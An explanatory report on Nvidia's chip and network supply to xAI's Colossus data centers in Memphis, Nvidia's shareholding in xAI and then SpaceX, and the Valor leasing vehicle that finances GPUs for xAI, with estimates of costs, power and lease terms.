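# Nvidia's investments in xAI and its chip supply to the Colossus data centers

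## What Nvidia supplies to Colossus

Nvidia, an American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, supplies the processors in Colossus and the network that connects them. Colossus is the group of data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI trains its Grok language models. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build those models. His rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed it in February 2026, and the AI business is now called SpaceXAI. Nvidia has also invested in xAI, which makes it a part-owner of its own customer. How much that matters depends partly on the amount of hardware, and public counts of it differ considerably.

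The processors are GPUs, or graphics processing units. Nvidia first made them to draw video games, and they suit AI because they do thousands of simple calculations at once. A large model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, do not fit in one GPU's memory, and one GPU would take thousands of years to do the arithmetic. Engineers therefore spread the model over a group of GPUs, make many copies of the group, and give each copy a different slice of the training text. Each copy calculates how the parameters should change, and all the copies must average their results before any can start the next step. One late message in that exchange holds up a hundred thousand chips, so anyone who buys GPUs on this scale also has to buy a very fast network.

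### The first 100,000 GPUs

Colossus 1, the older of the two main sites, opened in 2024 with 100,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation GPUs. NVIDIA (2024) announced that October that it and xAI had built the site in 122 days, and that training had begun 19 days after the first rack (a cabinet of servers) arrived.

Those are Nvidia's figures, but the 122 days are fairly well supported. *Colossus 1* (2026), part of the research institute Epoch AI's tracker of large data centers, dates the start of construction to April 24, 2024 and the full 100,000 GPUs to September 2, 131 days later. The 19 days are harder to check because Nvidia did not say how many GPUs were running when training began, and Epoch AI lists only about 25,000 in place on August 11.

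SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1, 2026 ahead of its share listing, also says the first cluster took 122 days to build and lists it at about 130 megawatts of "compute power". SpaceX compares this with an industry benchmark of roughly two years for a 100-megawatt data center. Four months is fast, but the comparison somewhat favors xAI because the benchmark is for building on empty land, and xAI moved into the shell of a former Electrolux factory.

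### The Spectrum-X network

Nvidia's October 2024 announcement was mostly about the network. Colossus 1 uses Spectrum-X, Nvidia's version of Ethernet, the standard that also connects office computers. The hardware consists of switches, whose ports carry up to 800 gigabits per second, and Nvidia network cards in the servers.

It addresses the problem of flow collisions. A flow is a stream of data packets from one machine to another. A big cluster has many equally short routes between any two machines, and an ordinary Ethernet switch picks one by applying a fixed formula to the addresses on the packet. Every packet in the flow then takes the same route, which keeps them in order. But the formula ignores traffic, so two flows can land on the same cable while the one beside it is idle. If each flow could have filled a 400-gigabit link, each now gets 200 and takes twice as long. An office network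 carries thousands of small flows that start at different times, so the load evens out. AI training produces a few enormous flows that all start together, so one collision can delay everything.

With adaptive routing, the switch sends each packet down the least busy route instead of using the fixed formula. Packets then arrive out of order, so the receiving network card writes each one directly to its proper place in memory. Rerouting does not help when many machines send to one machine at once, because every route ends in the same cable. Congestion control handles this case by having the switches signal that their queues are growing, so that the senders slow down before the queues overflow.

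Nvidia reports that Colossus maintained 95% data throughput with Spectrum-X, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet at that scale, and lost no packets to flow collisions. A transfer that takes one second on a perfect network would take about 1.05 seconds at 95% and 1.67 seconds at 60%. The announcement doesn't define "standard" or give test conditions for the 60% figure, and a carefully tuned rival network might well do better. It also gives no figure for InfiniBand, a more specialized kind of network that Nvidia also sells. Nvidia claimed only that Spectrum-X brings to Ethernet some features previously available only with InfiniBand.

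### How the chips reach Memphis

Nvidia usually supplies its GPUs to server makers, which add memory, storage, power supplies and cooling, and deliver whole racks to the customer. Musk said in June 2024 that Dell was assembling half of the racks for xAI's supercomputer and Supermicro the other half. Each of Supermicro's racks holds 64 GPUs, in eight servers of eight. Supermicro's promotional page *xAI Colossus* advertises the company's liquid cooling, which runs directly to the chips.

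This arrangement makes the trade hard to measure from outside. When xAI orders a rack from Dell, Nvidia may record a sale to Dell. Nvidia's accounts don't show what Colossus has cost. In addition, some of the chips belong to a leasing company, not to xAI.

H100s, the main Hopper model, were scarce in those years, and more than one of Musk's companies wanted them. In June 2024 CNBC reported, based on internal Nvidia emails, that Musk had told Nvidia to send chips meant for Tesla, his car company, to X and xAI. A December 2023 memo described 12,000 H100s going to X, his social network, instead of Tesla, which would get X's later orders in exchange. CNBC estimated that the swap delayed more than $500 million worth of Tesla's chips by months.

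Musk defended the swap on X, saying that Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse, and that an extension to its Texas factory with room for 50,000 H100s was almost complete. The memo concerned a cluster at X and was written about four months before work on Colossus 1 began, so it is weak evidence that Tesla's chips ended up in Memphis. It is better evidence that Musk freely moved Nvidia's deliveries between his companies, including Tesla, which had public shareholders.

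### Expansion, and a unit for counting unlike chips

When Nvidia made its October 2024 announcement, xAI was already doubling Colossus 1 to 200,000 Hopper GPUs. According to Epoch AI, 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, which have more memory, were running by February 17, 2025. In July 2025 xAI added 30,000 GPUs of the next generation, Blackwell. They came as GB200s, which package Blackwell GPUs with a general-purpose Nvidia processor.

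The sources broadly agree on the size of Colossus 1. In September 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou 2025), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the site at roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s, about 30,000 GB200s and about 300 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates 340 megawatts. Anthropic, which rents computing capacity from SpaceX, put the site at more than 220,000 GPUs in May 2026. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune along with Anthropic's rental.

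GPU counts are misleading when a site mixes chip generations, so Epoch AI converts them into H100 equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of a single H100. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so the 200,000 Hopper chips count as 200,000 units. The 30,000 GB200s add 76,000 units, or about 2.5 each, bringing the total to 276,000. The unit leaves out memory, the network, and how much of the day a chip spends doing useful work, so it measures what a site could do at best.

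Epoch AI's figures are also partly inferences from cooling equipment. Its estimate for Colossus 1 fell to 209,000 H100 equivalents in September 2025, after xAI removed some chillers, and was back at 276,000 by November. The lower estimate reflects how much computing power the remaining equipment could have cooled, and xAI presumably did not remove and reinstall the hardware itself.

### Colossus 2

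xAI began clearing land for the second site in February 2025. According to the S-1, its first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors drawing 210 megawatts, and took 91 days to bring online. The second had 110,000 GB300s, a later Blackwell version, drawing 220 megawatts, and took 64 days. A further phase of at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 megawatts was not yet fully operational when SpaceX filed.

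SpaceX gave no dates for these clusters. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates them by matching the filing to satellite images of coolers, batteries and gas turbines. In early 2026, Musk declared the site the first gigawatt training cluster in the world, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online*.

| Date | Computing hardware at Colossus 2 | Power | Basis |
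|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 278,000 H100 equivalents | 239 MW | Estimate, Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | No count | 1 GW | Musk's announcement, in Teslarati |
| April 2026 | 556,000 H100 equivalents | 490 MW | Estimate, Epoch AI |
| June 1, 2026 | 220,000 GPUs online, at least 220,000 more to come | 430 MW, over 400 MW more to come | Filing, SpaceX |
| June 15, 2026 | 1,112,000 H100 equivalents | 946 MW | Estimate, Epoch AI |

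SpaceX and Epoch AI measure power slightly differently. Epoch AI interprets SpaceX's "compute power" as the power drawn by the GPU servers alone. Epoch AI's own measure, "IT power", is slightly higher. Neither includes cooling.

That difference is far too small to make the one-gigawatt claim true. In mid-January 2026, Epoch AI still put the site at 239 megawatts. *Musk's company is the first in the world*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet Komersant that repeated the claim, mentions seven gas turbines of 35 megawatts each, or 245 megawatts in total. In the June filing, SpaceX claimed about 1.0 gigawatt for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. Musk may have meant something else, such as the power the site would eventually have, but as a statement about running chips, the announcement was about five months early.

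Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 as the largest AI data center from September 2024 until June 2025, when a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle passed it. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would become the largest in July 2026.

### "Exclusively" Nvidia

Musk's public commitment to Nvidia grew firmer during 2026. In March, he said only that SpaceX AI and Tesla expected to keep buying Nvidia chips (Reuters, *Musk says SpaceX AI, Tesla will keep ordering Nvidia chips at scale*). In early August, when SpaceX reported its quarterly results, he said the company would build exclusively on Nvidia. Leong (2026), in *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers*, called this an "exclusive hardware commitment".

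Later that month NVIDIA (2026) announced that SpaceXAI would expand using Vera Rubin systems, the generation after Blackwell, which come with Spectrum-X networking. SpaceXAI will also install Nvidia's Vera processors for the ordinary computing around an AI model, such as running code the model writes, and plans to put an adapted Vera Rubin system on a satellite.

The scope of "exclusively" is unclear. In its S-1 two months earlier, SpaceX had described Terafab, a project with Tesla (Intel joined in April 2026) to manufacture computing hardware, and said it intended to design and make its own chips, partly to protect against shortages. The two statements are consistent if the August one covers only the GPUs SpaceX buys over the next few years, but not if it covers every chip SpaceX will ever use.

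In late September 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, or 550,000 GPUs in total, according to 卜's *马斯克放话：Colossus 2部署的英伟达芯片年底或增加一倍* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. At about 2.5 H100 equivalents each, they would match nearly 1.4 million H100s. The count is plausible because Epoch AI's June estimate works out to about 440,000 chips, and xAI had three more months to add to them. Musk expected another 220,000 GB300s to start running the following week, 220,000 in November and, if all went well, 220,000 more by the end of December, which would bring the total to 1.21 million GPUs.

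The December target looks doubtful on power alone. Based on the S-1, each GB300 accounts for about 2 kilowatts, so 1.21 million GPUs would draw roughly 2.4 gigawatts before cooling. In August, Epoch AI projected 1.5 gigawatts for February 2027, once a third building is complete. The gap is wide, although the projection predates Musk's schedule and xAI has beaten outsiders' expectations before.

In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction across all of SpaceX's sites in early November and thought the company's estimate of about 13 gigawatts in 2027 was possible. On November 29 Musk posted that a 500-kilovolt link to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal utility, would bring Colossus 2 almost 1 gigawatt more. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), the utility has not confirmed the amount or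 a date, and the last approval on record was for more than 100 megawatts.

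## Nvidia's shareholding, from xAI to SpaceX

Nvidia owned 130.5 million SpaceX shares, worth $19.68 billion, on September 30, 2026, as Beren (2026) reported in *SpaceX Just Passed Intel as Nvidia’s Largest Holding*. Nvidia got most of them when SpaceX bought xAI and exchanged xAI shares for its own. It is less clear how much Nvidia paid. The press has reported two figures, $2 billion and $10 billion, which probably describe different purchases.

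### Buying into xAI

xAI raised $6 billion in its Series C funding round, which closed in December 2024. In the announcement, xAI (2024) listed a dozen financial investors, including Valor Equity Partners, which later set up the company that leases Nvidia chips to xAI. It listed Nvidia and its rival AMD separately as "strategic investors", meaning companies that buy shares partly to help their own business. Nvidia's reason was fairly clear, since xAI was then doubling the size of Colossus 1, which uses Nvidia chips.

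xAI gave no individual amounts, but Nvidia's accounts put a rough ceiling on its own. Every quarter Nvidia reports a single total for what it added to its stakes in private companies. The figures below combine a passage from its annual report, copied in edgar.tools' *Non-marketable Equity Securities* (2026), with the quarterly reports that Nvidia filed for October 2025 and Nvidia (2026) filed for July 2026. Some come from subtracting one period from another.

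| Period | Net additions to all private stakes | Events at xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2024 to January 26, 2025 | $479 million | Series C |
| January 27 to July 27, 2025 | $948 million | Merger with X |
| July 28 to October 26, 2025 | $3.7 billion | Reports of the chip financing |
| October 27, 2025 to January 25, 2026 | $12.8 billion | Series E |

The ceiling is approximate because the additions are net, so a sale of another holding could offset part of a purchase. Still, Nvidia probably bought less than 8% of the Series C, and likely much less, since it was funding other startups too. If it bought any xAI shares in mid-2025, it didn't buy many, because only $299 million of that year's $948 million falls between late April and late July.

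Nvidia made its big purchase of xAI shares in January 2026, when xAI raised $20 billion in its Series E. Nvidia was again a strategic investor, this time alongside the networking equipment maker Cisco. The Series E was a sale of xAI's own shares, separate from the roughly $20 billion in chip financing that Bloomberg had reported in October 2025.

### Becoming a SpaceX shareholder

Nvidia's new xAI shares soon became SpaceX shares, because SpaceX acquired xAI effective February 2, 2026, and paid in its own stock. xAI had already absorbed X in March 2025. Nvidia had backed an AI developer and now owned a small piece of a business that also launched rockets and sold satellite internet. AI is still a large part of that business. Beren put the AI segment's revenue at $7.6 billion in SpaceX's latest quarter, out of $14.6 billion in total.

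SpaceX split each share into five in May 2026, and all share counts and prices here are post-split. It listed on June 12 at $135 a share, raising $75 billion, according to a stock note on Webull. TechSpot's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) reports that the price had risen more than 56% within days.

The listing also made Nvidia's stake public. Large investors must report their US-listed shares to the US securities regulator every quarter on Form 13F. Nvidia's filing of August 14 showed 122,764,805 SpaceX shares, worth nearly $21 billion on June 30, or about $171 each. Doan (2026) noted in *Nvidia has $21 billion SpaceX stake, $30 billion in Intel shares* that Nvidia had not given a value for the position before. AMD disclosed a SpaceX stake in the same round of filings, according to Benzinga's *SpaceX Stock Is Everywhere* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet,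 did too, with about 551 million shares, more than four times as many as Nvidia.

Nvidia's next 13F, filed on November 16, listed 130.5 million SpaceX shares, 7.7 million more than in June. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Filing Shows 7.7 Million More SpaceX Shares* (2026) also reported the increase. The stake was worth less, though, because the share price had dropped to about $151. SpaceX still became Nvidia's largest listed holding, mainly because Nvidia sold a quarter of its Intel shares.

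The source of the 7.7 million shares is uncertain. They may have come from SpaceX's purchase of Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor. SpaceX completed the purchase on August 14 and paid entirely in stock, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. Anysphere's shareholders therefore received SpaceX shares. At the September price, 7.7 million shares would be worth about 2% of the $60 billion. That is a plausible size for a strategic investor's stake, but Nvidia could also have bought the shares on the market.

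Every $10 change in SpaceX's share price now changes the value of Nvidia's stake by about $1.3 billion. Webull gave a low of $104.83 and a high of $225.64, with the stock recently at about $140. At that price, the stake would be worth $18.3 billion.

### What a 13F leaves out

A 13F shows Nvidia's holdings on a single date, about six weeks before Nvidia files it. It gives each holding's share count and market value, but not its purchase price or purchase date. It also leaves out private companies, so no 13F ever listed xAI, and none would list a stake in the company that leases chips to xAI.

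It can also badly understate a holding in a listed company. TechSpot gave the example of Nebius, which rents out AI computing. Nvidia's August filing listed a Nebius stake of $329 million, but Nvidia controlled 9.3% of the company. Most of that was in a warrant (a right to acquire shares later) that Nvidia could not use until September 11.

### How Nvidia books the shares

Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to April 26, describes different methods for valuing stakes in private and public companies. Nvidia records a private stake at cost, minus any impairment (a write-down for lost value), until an observable transaction gives a new price. Suppose Nvidia pays $50 a share and the startup later sells similar shares for $80. Nvidia then raises its valuation to $80 a share and records a gain of $30 a share. If there is no such sale, the valuation stays at $50, however well the startup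 seems to be doing.

After a company lists its shares, Nvidia values its stake at the market price at the end of each quarter. It records changes in that value under "other income", which is separate from chip revenue and operating profit but counts toward net income. In the six months to July 26, 2026, Nvidia's gains on all its equity stakes came to $23.7 billion, about a sixth of its pre-tax profit.

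SpaceX's part of this is harder to determine because Nvidia does not report gains by company. The fall in SpaceX's share price between June 30 and September 30 would have reduced the value of the shares Nvidia held in June by about $2.4 billion. That is small relative to Nvidia's operating profit, which was $63.7 billion in a single quarter.

Nvidia also may not be able to sell its shares at the price it records. Early investors often agree to a lock-up, a period after a listing when they may not sell. Nvidia had $36.9 billion of listed shares under short-term lock-ups in late July, and Beren reported $21.0 billion under lock-up in the following quarter. Nvidia does not name the companies, but SpaceX is probably among them, at least in the July figure, since about $80 billion of Alphabet's $94 billion SpaceX stake was under a short-term lock-up in August.

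### What Nvidia paid

Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Nvidia was investing up to $2 billion through a special purpose vehicle, a separate company created for one transaction, which would buy Nvidia's chips for xAI to use. CNBC, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia put about $10 billion into the Series E, xAI's share sale in January 2026. Both reports can be true because they describe different financings. The 2025 investment probably gave Nvidia a stake in the company that owns the chips, and the Series E a stake in xAI that is now a stake in SpaceX.

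The two are easy to mix up. Doan's August article on the $21 billion stake mentioned only the earlier investment, and described it as up to $2 billion put "into xAI", so a reader could conclude that Nvidia had made ten times its money.

Tesla's investment offers a way to check. The calculation that follows is an estimate, not a disclosed figure, and it assumes that Nvidia paid the same Series E price as Tesla. Tesla spent $2 billion in that round, and its shares became 18,990,195 SpaceX shares, so each cost about $105.32. At that price:

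- Nvidia's 122,764,805 shares come to about $12.9 billion.
- $10 billion buys about 95 million shares.
- $2 billion buys about 19 million shares.

So a $2 billion investment could explain the holding only if Nvidia bought nearly all of it at about $16 a share, far below the Series E price. Nvidia's accounts for 2024 and early 2025 rule out a purchase of that size. The $10 billion figure fits much better, though it leaves about 28 million shares unexplained.

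Earlier rounds are the most obvious source of the 28 million shares, but the Series C alone probably can't account for them. Even if all $479 million of that quarter's additions went to xAI, the money would cover 28 million shares only at about $17 each, a sixth of the Series E price. Counting everything Nvidia added through July 2025 raises that to about $51, but only if no other startup received any money, which is implausible. Some of the shares may therefore have come from elsewhere. Part of the $2 billion may have bought xAI shares after all, or Nvidia may have spent somewhat more than $10 billion in the Series E. It may also have bought shares in the listing, which Beren mentions, along with the xAI investment, as an origin of the stake.

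Nvidia's accounts are consistent with a purchase of about $10 billion but don't prove it. The company added $12.8 billion to its private stakes in the quarter of the Series E, but it had also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, subject to closing conditions. The two investments in full would exceed $12.8 billion, so if the CNBC figure is right, most of the Anthropic money must have come later.

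There is better evidence from the quarter in which SpaceX listed, when Nvidia moved $12.3 billion out of its private stakes, mostly because companies it had invested in began trading publicly. If nearly all of that was SpaceX, Nvidia had been carrying its SpaceX shares at about $100 each, close to the price Tesla paid. The $12.3 billion would include any earlier write-ups, so the original cost was probably lower. Together with CNBC's report, this suggests that Nvidia paid between $10 billion and a little over $12 billion for the shares it held in June. On that estimate, the stake had gained roughly $9 billion to $11 billion by June 30, a good return in a few months but far less than tenfold.

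Confirmation would have to come from the companies. A record of how many xAI shares Nvidia bought in each round, and at what price, would show what its SpaceX stake cost. Establishing what happened to the $2 billion would also require a list of the vehicle's owners and how much each put in.

### What the shares let Nvidia do

Nvidia's SpaceX shares give it very little say over xAI. SpaceX's listed Class A shares carry one vote each, while its Class B shares carry ten. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board. SpaceX said in its S-1 that Musk would be able to control the outcome of any matter requiring shareholder approval, so even Alphabet, whose holding is much larger than Nvidia's, can't outvote him.

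The shares also carry no separate claim on Colossus or the Grok models, because xAI is now part of SpaceX. Nvidia would need a separate agreement to get a board seat or access to internal plans. AMD's experience suggests that owning shares does not secure chip orders. AMD invested in the same Series C as Nvidia and still had a SpaceX stake in August 2026, the month Musk said the company would build exclusively on Nvidia. Any influence Nvidia has over xAI probably comes mostly from supplying chips that xAI would struggle to replace.

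## The company that buys Nvidia chips and leases them to xAI

Nvidia invested in Valor Compute Infrastructure (VCI), a company that buys Nvidia chips and leases them to xAI. Apollo (2026), a large investment firm, confirmed this on January 7, 2026, when it announced $3.5 billion of financing for VCI. VCI was spending $5.4 billion on computing equipment for xAI, and Apollo described Nvidia as VCI's "anchor Limited Partner". A limited partner invests in a fund without running it, and can lose only what it has paid in or promised. An anchor is a large early investor that helps attract others. Apollo did not say how much Nvidia invested.

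Valor Equity Partners runs VCI. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, is a close friend of Musk and a director of SpaceX, so he has an interest on both sides of the lease.

### How the money moves

VCI first collects money from lenders and investors. Funds managed by Apollo led the $3.5 billion financing, which appears to have been a loan. That leaves about $1.9 billion of equity from Nvidia and Valor's other investors.

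VCI then spends the $5.4 billion on equipment for Colossus 2, including Nvidia's GB200s. Apollo did not say how many chips that includes. If the money bought the whole first cluster there, about 110,000 GB200s, each would have cost about $49,000, which is plausible for a chip plus its share of the rack and network.

VCI then leases the equipment to an xAI subsidiary called CTC under a triple net lease, meaning that the tenant pays for insurance, taxes and maintenance on top of the rent. This lets VCI own the machines and collect rent without having to run a data center.

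In a vehicle like this, the rent normally pays the lenders' interest and principal first, and the investors get what is left. Gracias said VCI's investors would receive cash every quarter and "upside through ownership of the compute assets", meaning that VCI expects its chips to still be worth something when the lease ends. The lenders mostly need xAI to keep paying, while the investors also need a decent market for five-year-old GPUs.

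For xAI, the attraction is that it gets the chips without finding $5.4 billion at once or selling more of its own shares.

### The October plan and what followed

Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025) made the plan public, relying on unnamed sources. The special purpose vehicle's chips were meant for Colossus 2. According to reports at the time, the vehicle would raise about $7.5 billion in equity, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia, and up to $12.5 billion in debt, and would lease the chips to xAI for five years.

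Valor did this in installments. Longport's *PE giant Apollo provides $3 billion in financing to purchase NVIDIA chips*, which relays reporting by The Information, dates Apollo's $3.5 billion loan to November 2025, two months before the announcement. It also says that in February 2026 Apollo was about to finance a similar vehicle and planned to buy some of its equity.

| | October 2025 plan | VCI's $5.4 billion purchase | February 2026 vehicle |
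|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | Up to $12.5 billion | $3.5 billion | About $3.4 billion |
| Equity | About $7.5 billion | About $1.9 billion | About $1.9 billion |
| Total | $20 billion | $5.4 billion | About $5.3 billion |
| Share that is debt | 63% | 65% | 64% |

The October reports described the structure well, since the mix of debt and equity barely changed. They were less reliable about timing and size, because no one raised $20 billion at once.

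The equity in the $5.4 billion purchase totaled about $1.9 billion, and other investors supplied part of it. Nvidia must therefore have put in less than $2 billion at that stage. It may have spread its $2 billion over several purchases, or never invested the full amount.

### Three leases, $20.2 billion of rent

SpaceX's S-1 describes three leases with Valor without naming VCI. The October 2025 lease is almost certainly the one Apollo helped finance, because adding back what xAI had paid by the end of 2025 gives an opening debt of about $5.33 billion, close to VCI's $5.4 billion.

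| Lease signed | Total payments over its life | Amount financed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $6,986 million | About $5.3 billion (estimate) |
| January 2026 | $6,633 million | $5,365 million |
| April 2026 | $6,587 million | Probably about $5.3 billion (estimate) |
| Total | $20,206 million | About $16 billion (estimate) |

The $20.2 billion is the rent due under the leases, including interest, on perhaps $16 billion of chips. The $20 billion in the October plan was money for buying chips. Both figures are separate from the $20 billion Series E share sale.

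By April 30, 2026, xAI had paid $2,802 million of the rent, with $885 million paid in 2025 and $1,917 million in the first four months of 2026. If xAI paid the October lease in equal monthly amounts over five years, it would have owed only about $230 million for the last two months of 2025, so the lease probably began with a large advance payment, around 15% of the purchase price.

The April lease runs for five years. The earlier two seem to be about as long, because the last of their debt is due in 2030 under SpaceX's repayment schedule.

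The interest rate on the leases is probably about 10% to 11% a year, based on two rough estimates from SpaceX's accounts. At the end of March 2026, xAI owed $9.04 billion under the October and January leases and had about $11.7 billion of rent left to pay on them. The difference, about $2.7 billion, is interest. Given SpaceX's schedule for paying down the debt, that comes to about 11% a year. SpaceX also recorded $66 million of interest on the October lease for 2025. If interest started on November 10, when the parties amended that lease, the rate was about 10%.

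That was a little cheaper than xAI's other borrowing. In June 2025, xAI sold $3 billion of notes at 12.5%, even though they were secured, meaning that the lenders had a claim on assets if xAI failed to pay. Lending to xAI in 2025 was risky, so 10% to 11% for a loan backed by GPUs doesn't look out of line. But the comparison makes the leases look somewhat better for xAI than they were, because VCI also keeps the chips, while noteholders get only principal and interest.

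The rate looks worse after the February 2026 merger with SpaceX. In March, SpaceX borrowed from banks at 0.75 to 1.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate and used the money to pay off the 12.5% notes, which incurred a $518 million penalty. It kept the Valor leases and signed another in April. The Primer Desk (2026), an anonymous analysis of SpaceX's filings, reports that SpaceX sold five-year bonds in June at 5.35%.

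A better comparison is SpaceX's $40 billion deal from late in the year, which was also a GPU lease. *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* (Miller, 2026) reported in October that SpaceX called the deal the largest committed GPU financing ever. By late November, it had grown to $44 billion and was for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing* (Udinmwen, 2026).

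SpaceX signed the lease itself on December 1. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) summarizes the terms from SpaceX's filing. An Apollo affiliate manages the company that will own the chips. SpaceX pays 15% of the price of each batch in advance, which leaves about $43.6 billion to finance at an average interest rate of about 8.28%. With its own credit behind the deal, SpaceX got a rate two or three points below the one xAI seems to have paid Valor. The gap doesn't prove that Valor overcharged, because interest rates and SpaceX's finances may have changed between the two deals.

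### Why SpaceX records the leases as loans

SpaceX treats the October and January deals as failed sale-leasebacks. In a sale-leaseback, a company sells equipment for cash and rents it back. US accounting rules let the company take the equipment off its books only if the buyer gains control of it. Otherwise, the company must record the cash as a loan and keep the equipment on its books.

If the seller rents the equipment back for most of its useful life, or pays rent worth nearly its full price, the contract is a "finance lease" and the transaction does not count as a sale. SpaceX wrote that the Valor leases would have been finance leases. The terms support this, since the five-year term covers most of a GPU's useful life and the rent on the January lease is 24% more than the amount financed.

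Under failed sale-leaseback accounting, if xAI sells $100 of chips to VCI and rents them back, it keeps the $100 of chips on its books and adds $100 of debt. Each rent payment counts partly as interest and partly as repayment. On this basis, the Valor leases made up $9.04 billion of SpaceX's $29.1 billion of debt at the end of March 2026.

The accounting also suggests that VCI may not have ordered the chips directly from Nvidia. A sale-leaseback requires a seller, so SpaceX's accountants must have concluded that xAI controlled the equipment before VCI bought it. xAI may have ordered the racks and then sold them to VCI, perhaps before they were running. VCI's money would still reach Nvidia, but through xAI and the server makers.

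Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion from SpaceX's IPO*, a Fortune article, wrote that PwC, SpaceX's auditor, "refused" to treat the deal as a normal lease, though she also wrote, more cautiously, that this appeared to have happened. The S-1 contains no evidence that PwC forced the treatment on SpaceX, although the two may have disagreed privately. PwC approved the accounts without reservation. It drew attention to SpaceX's related-party transactions in general, but the only matter it singled out as especially difficult to audit was the estimated cost of long-term space and satellite contracts. SpaceX's managers prepare the accounts, and they could have reached the same treatment by applying the rule themselves.

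Roytburg also suggested, mostly wrongly, that a normal lease would have kept the financing off SpaceX's balance sheet. US companies now have to put nearly all leases longer than a year on the balance sheet, and SpaceX already had $1.56 billion of ordinary operating leases there at the end of 2025. Classifying the financing as a normal lease would have changed its label from debt to lease liability, and possibly changed the amount.

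### A director on both sides

Gracias gains from higher rent as the head of Valor, but he is also a large SpaceX shareholder and gains from lower rent in that role. Bloomberg's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026) put his economic stake in SpaceX at 4%, held through various funds. Roytburg gave 7.3%, which is probably his share of the Class A stock alone.

The stake does little to remove the conflict. If SpaceX overpaid by a dollar, Gracias's funds would lose about 4 cents through their SpaceX shares, while the leasing vehicle would receive the full dollar. Valor's share of that dollar would depend on its fees and its stake in the vehicle.

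Nell Minow, who chairs the governance firm ValueEdge Advisors, told Roytburg that the leases were "deeply troubling" and the worst related-party deal she had seen in about four decades. She complained that there was no evidence the two sides had bargained as strangers would.

Companies usually promise that a deal with an insider is "no less favorable" than one with an outsider. SpaceX made that promise about its agreements with Tesla but not about the Valor leases. Robert Willens, an accounting and tax expert at Columbia Business School, inferred that the Valor terms may be worse. If so, he said, part of the rent could be a "disguised dividend" to Gracias.

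The omission is weaker evidence than Willens suggests. SpaceX made the promise only about its own agreements with Tesla, and the next paragraph of the S-1, which covers xAI's agreements with Tesla, omits it too. SpaceX may have been unwilling to vouch for contracts that xAI signed before the merger. That wouldn't explain the omission for the April 2026 lease, because SpaceX already owned xAI when xAI signed it.

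Minow and Willens both found it notable that SpaceX didn't say whether Gracias recused himself from the board's decisions. SpaceX did not own xAI in October 2025, so its board had no obvious role in approving that month's lease. The parties signed the next lease in January and amended it on February 18, about two weeks after the merger. Whether Gracias recused himself matters most for the April lease and for any guarantee that SpaceX itself gave.

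Neither Valor nor SpaceX replied to Roytburg. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* reports that Valor also did not immediately respond to its reporters.

Apollo's involvement does not answer the critics, even though Apollo is an outsider and put up most of the money. Apollo only had to be satisfied that it would get its money back, and a high rent makes that more likely. Evidence about xAI's side of the deal, such as competing offers it turned down, would help. Without that evidence, the October lease looks defensible, given what xAI was paying elsewhere. The April lease is harder to defend, because its total payments are within 1% of the January lease's, and by then xAI had a much stronger parent.

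### What Nvidia has at risk

Nvidia reported $1.0 billion invested in infrastructure funds at the end of April 2026 and put its maximum loss on them at $2.3 billion. It did not name the funds. The $2.3 billion presumably includes money Nvidia had promised but not yet paid in.

VCI may well be one of these funds, since it invests in infrastructure, Nvidia is a limited partner, and the amounts are consistent with a commitment of up to $2 billion. This is an inference, though, and Nvidia could have been referring to other funds. Even if the whole $2.3 billion related to VCI, it would be less than 4% of Nvidia's operating profit in one quarter of 2026.

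Nvidia has since expanded this kind of financing through six partnerships with large financial institutions, including Apollo, to fund AI computing. Nvidia and its partners aim to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that the company might support "up to 25% of an opportunity" (Fortune, 2026). On a purchase the size of VCI's, that would be up to $1.35 billion.

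### If xAI stopped paying

If xAI defaulted before paying any rent, just after VCI had spent the $5.4 billion, and VCI could resell the chips for only half their cost, VCI would get $2.7 billion and be $2.7 billion short. This example also assumes that all of the $3.5 billion is debt, that lenders are paid before investors, and that selling the chips costs nothing.

| | Money put in | Loss with no guarantee | Loss if SpaceX pays under a guarantee |
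|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | $3.5 billion | $0.8 billion | None |
| VCI's investors, including Nvidia | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion | None |
| SpaceX | None | None | $2.7 billion |

Without a guarantee, the investors would lose everything, and the lenders would lose 23% of their money. Nvidia would lose $950 million if, for example, it had supplied half of the equity. The lenders recover all their money as long as the chips sell for at least 65% of their original price, which helps to explain why Apollo called its investment "downside-protected".

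If the guarantee pays in full, SpaceX and its shareholders would bear the loss. Nvidia owns about 1% of SpaceX, so its indirect share would be roughly $27 million.

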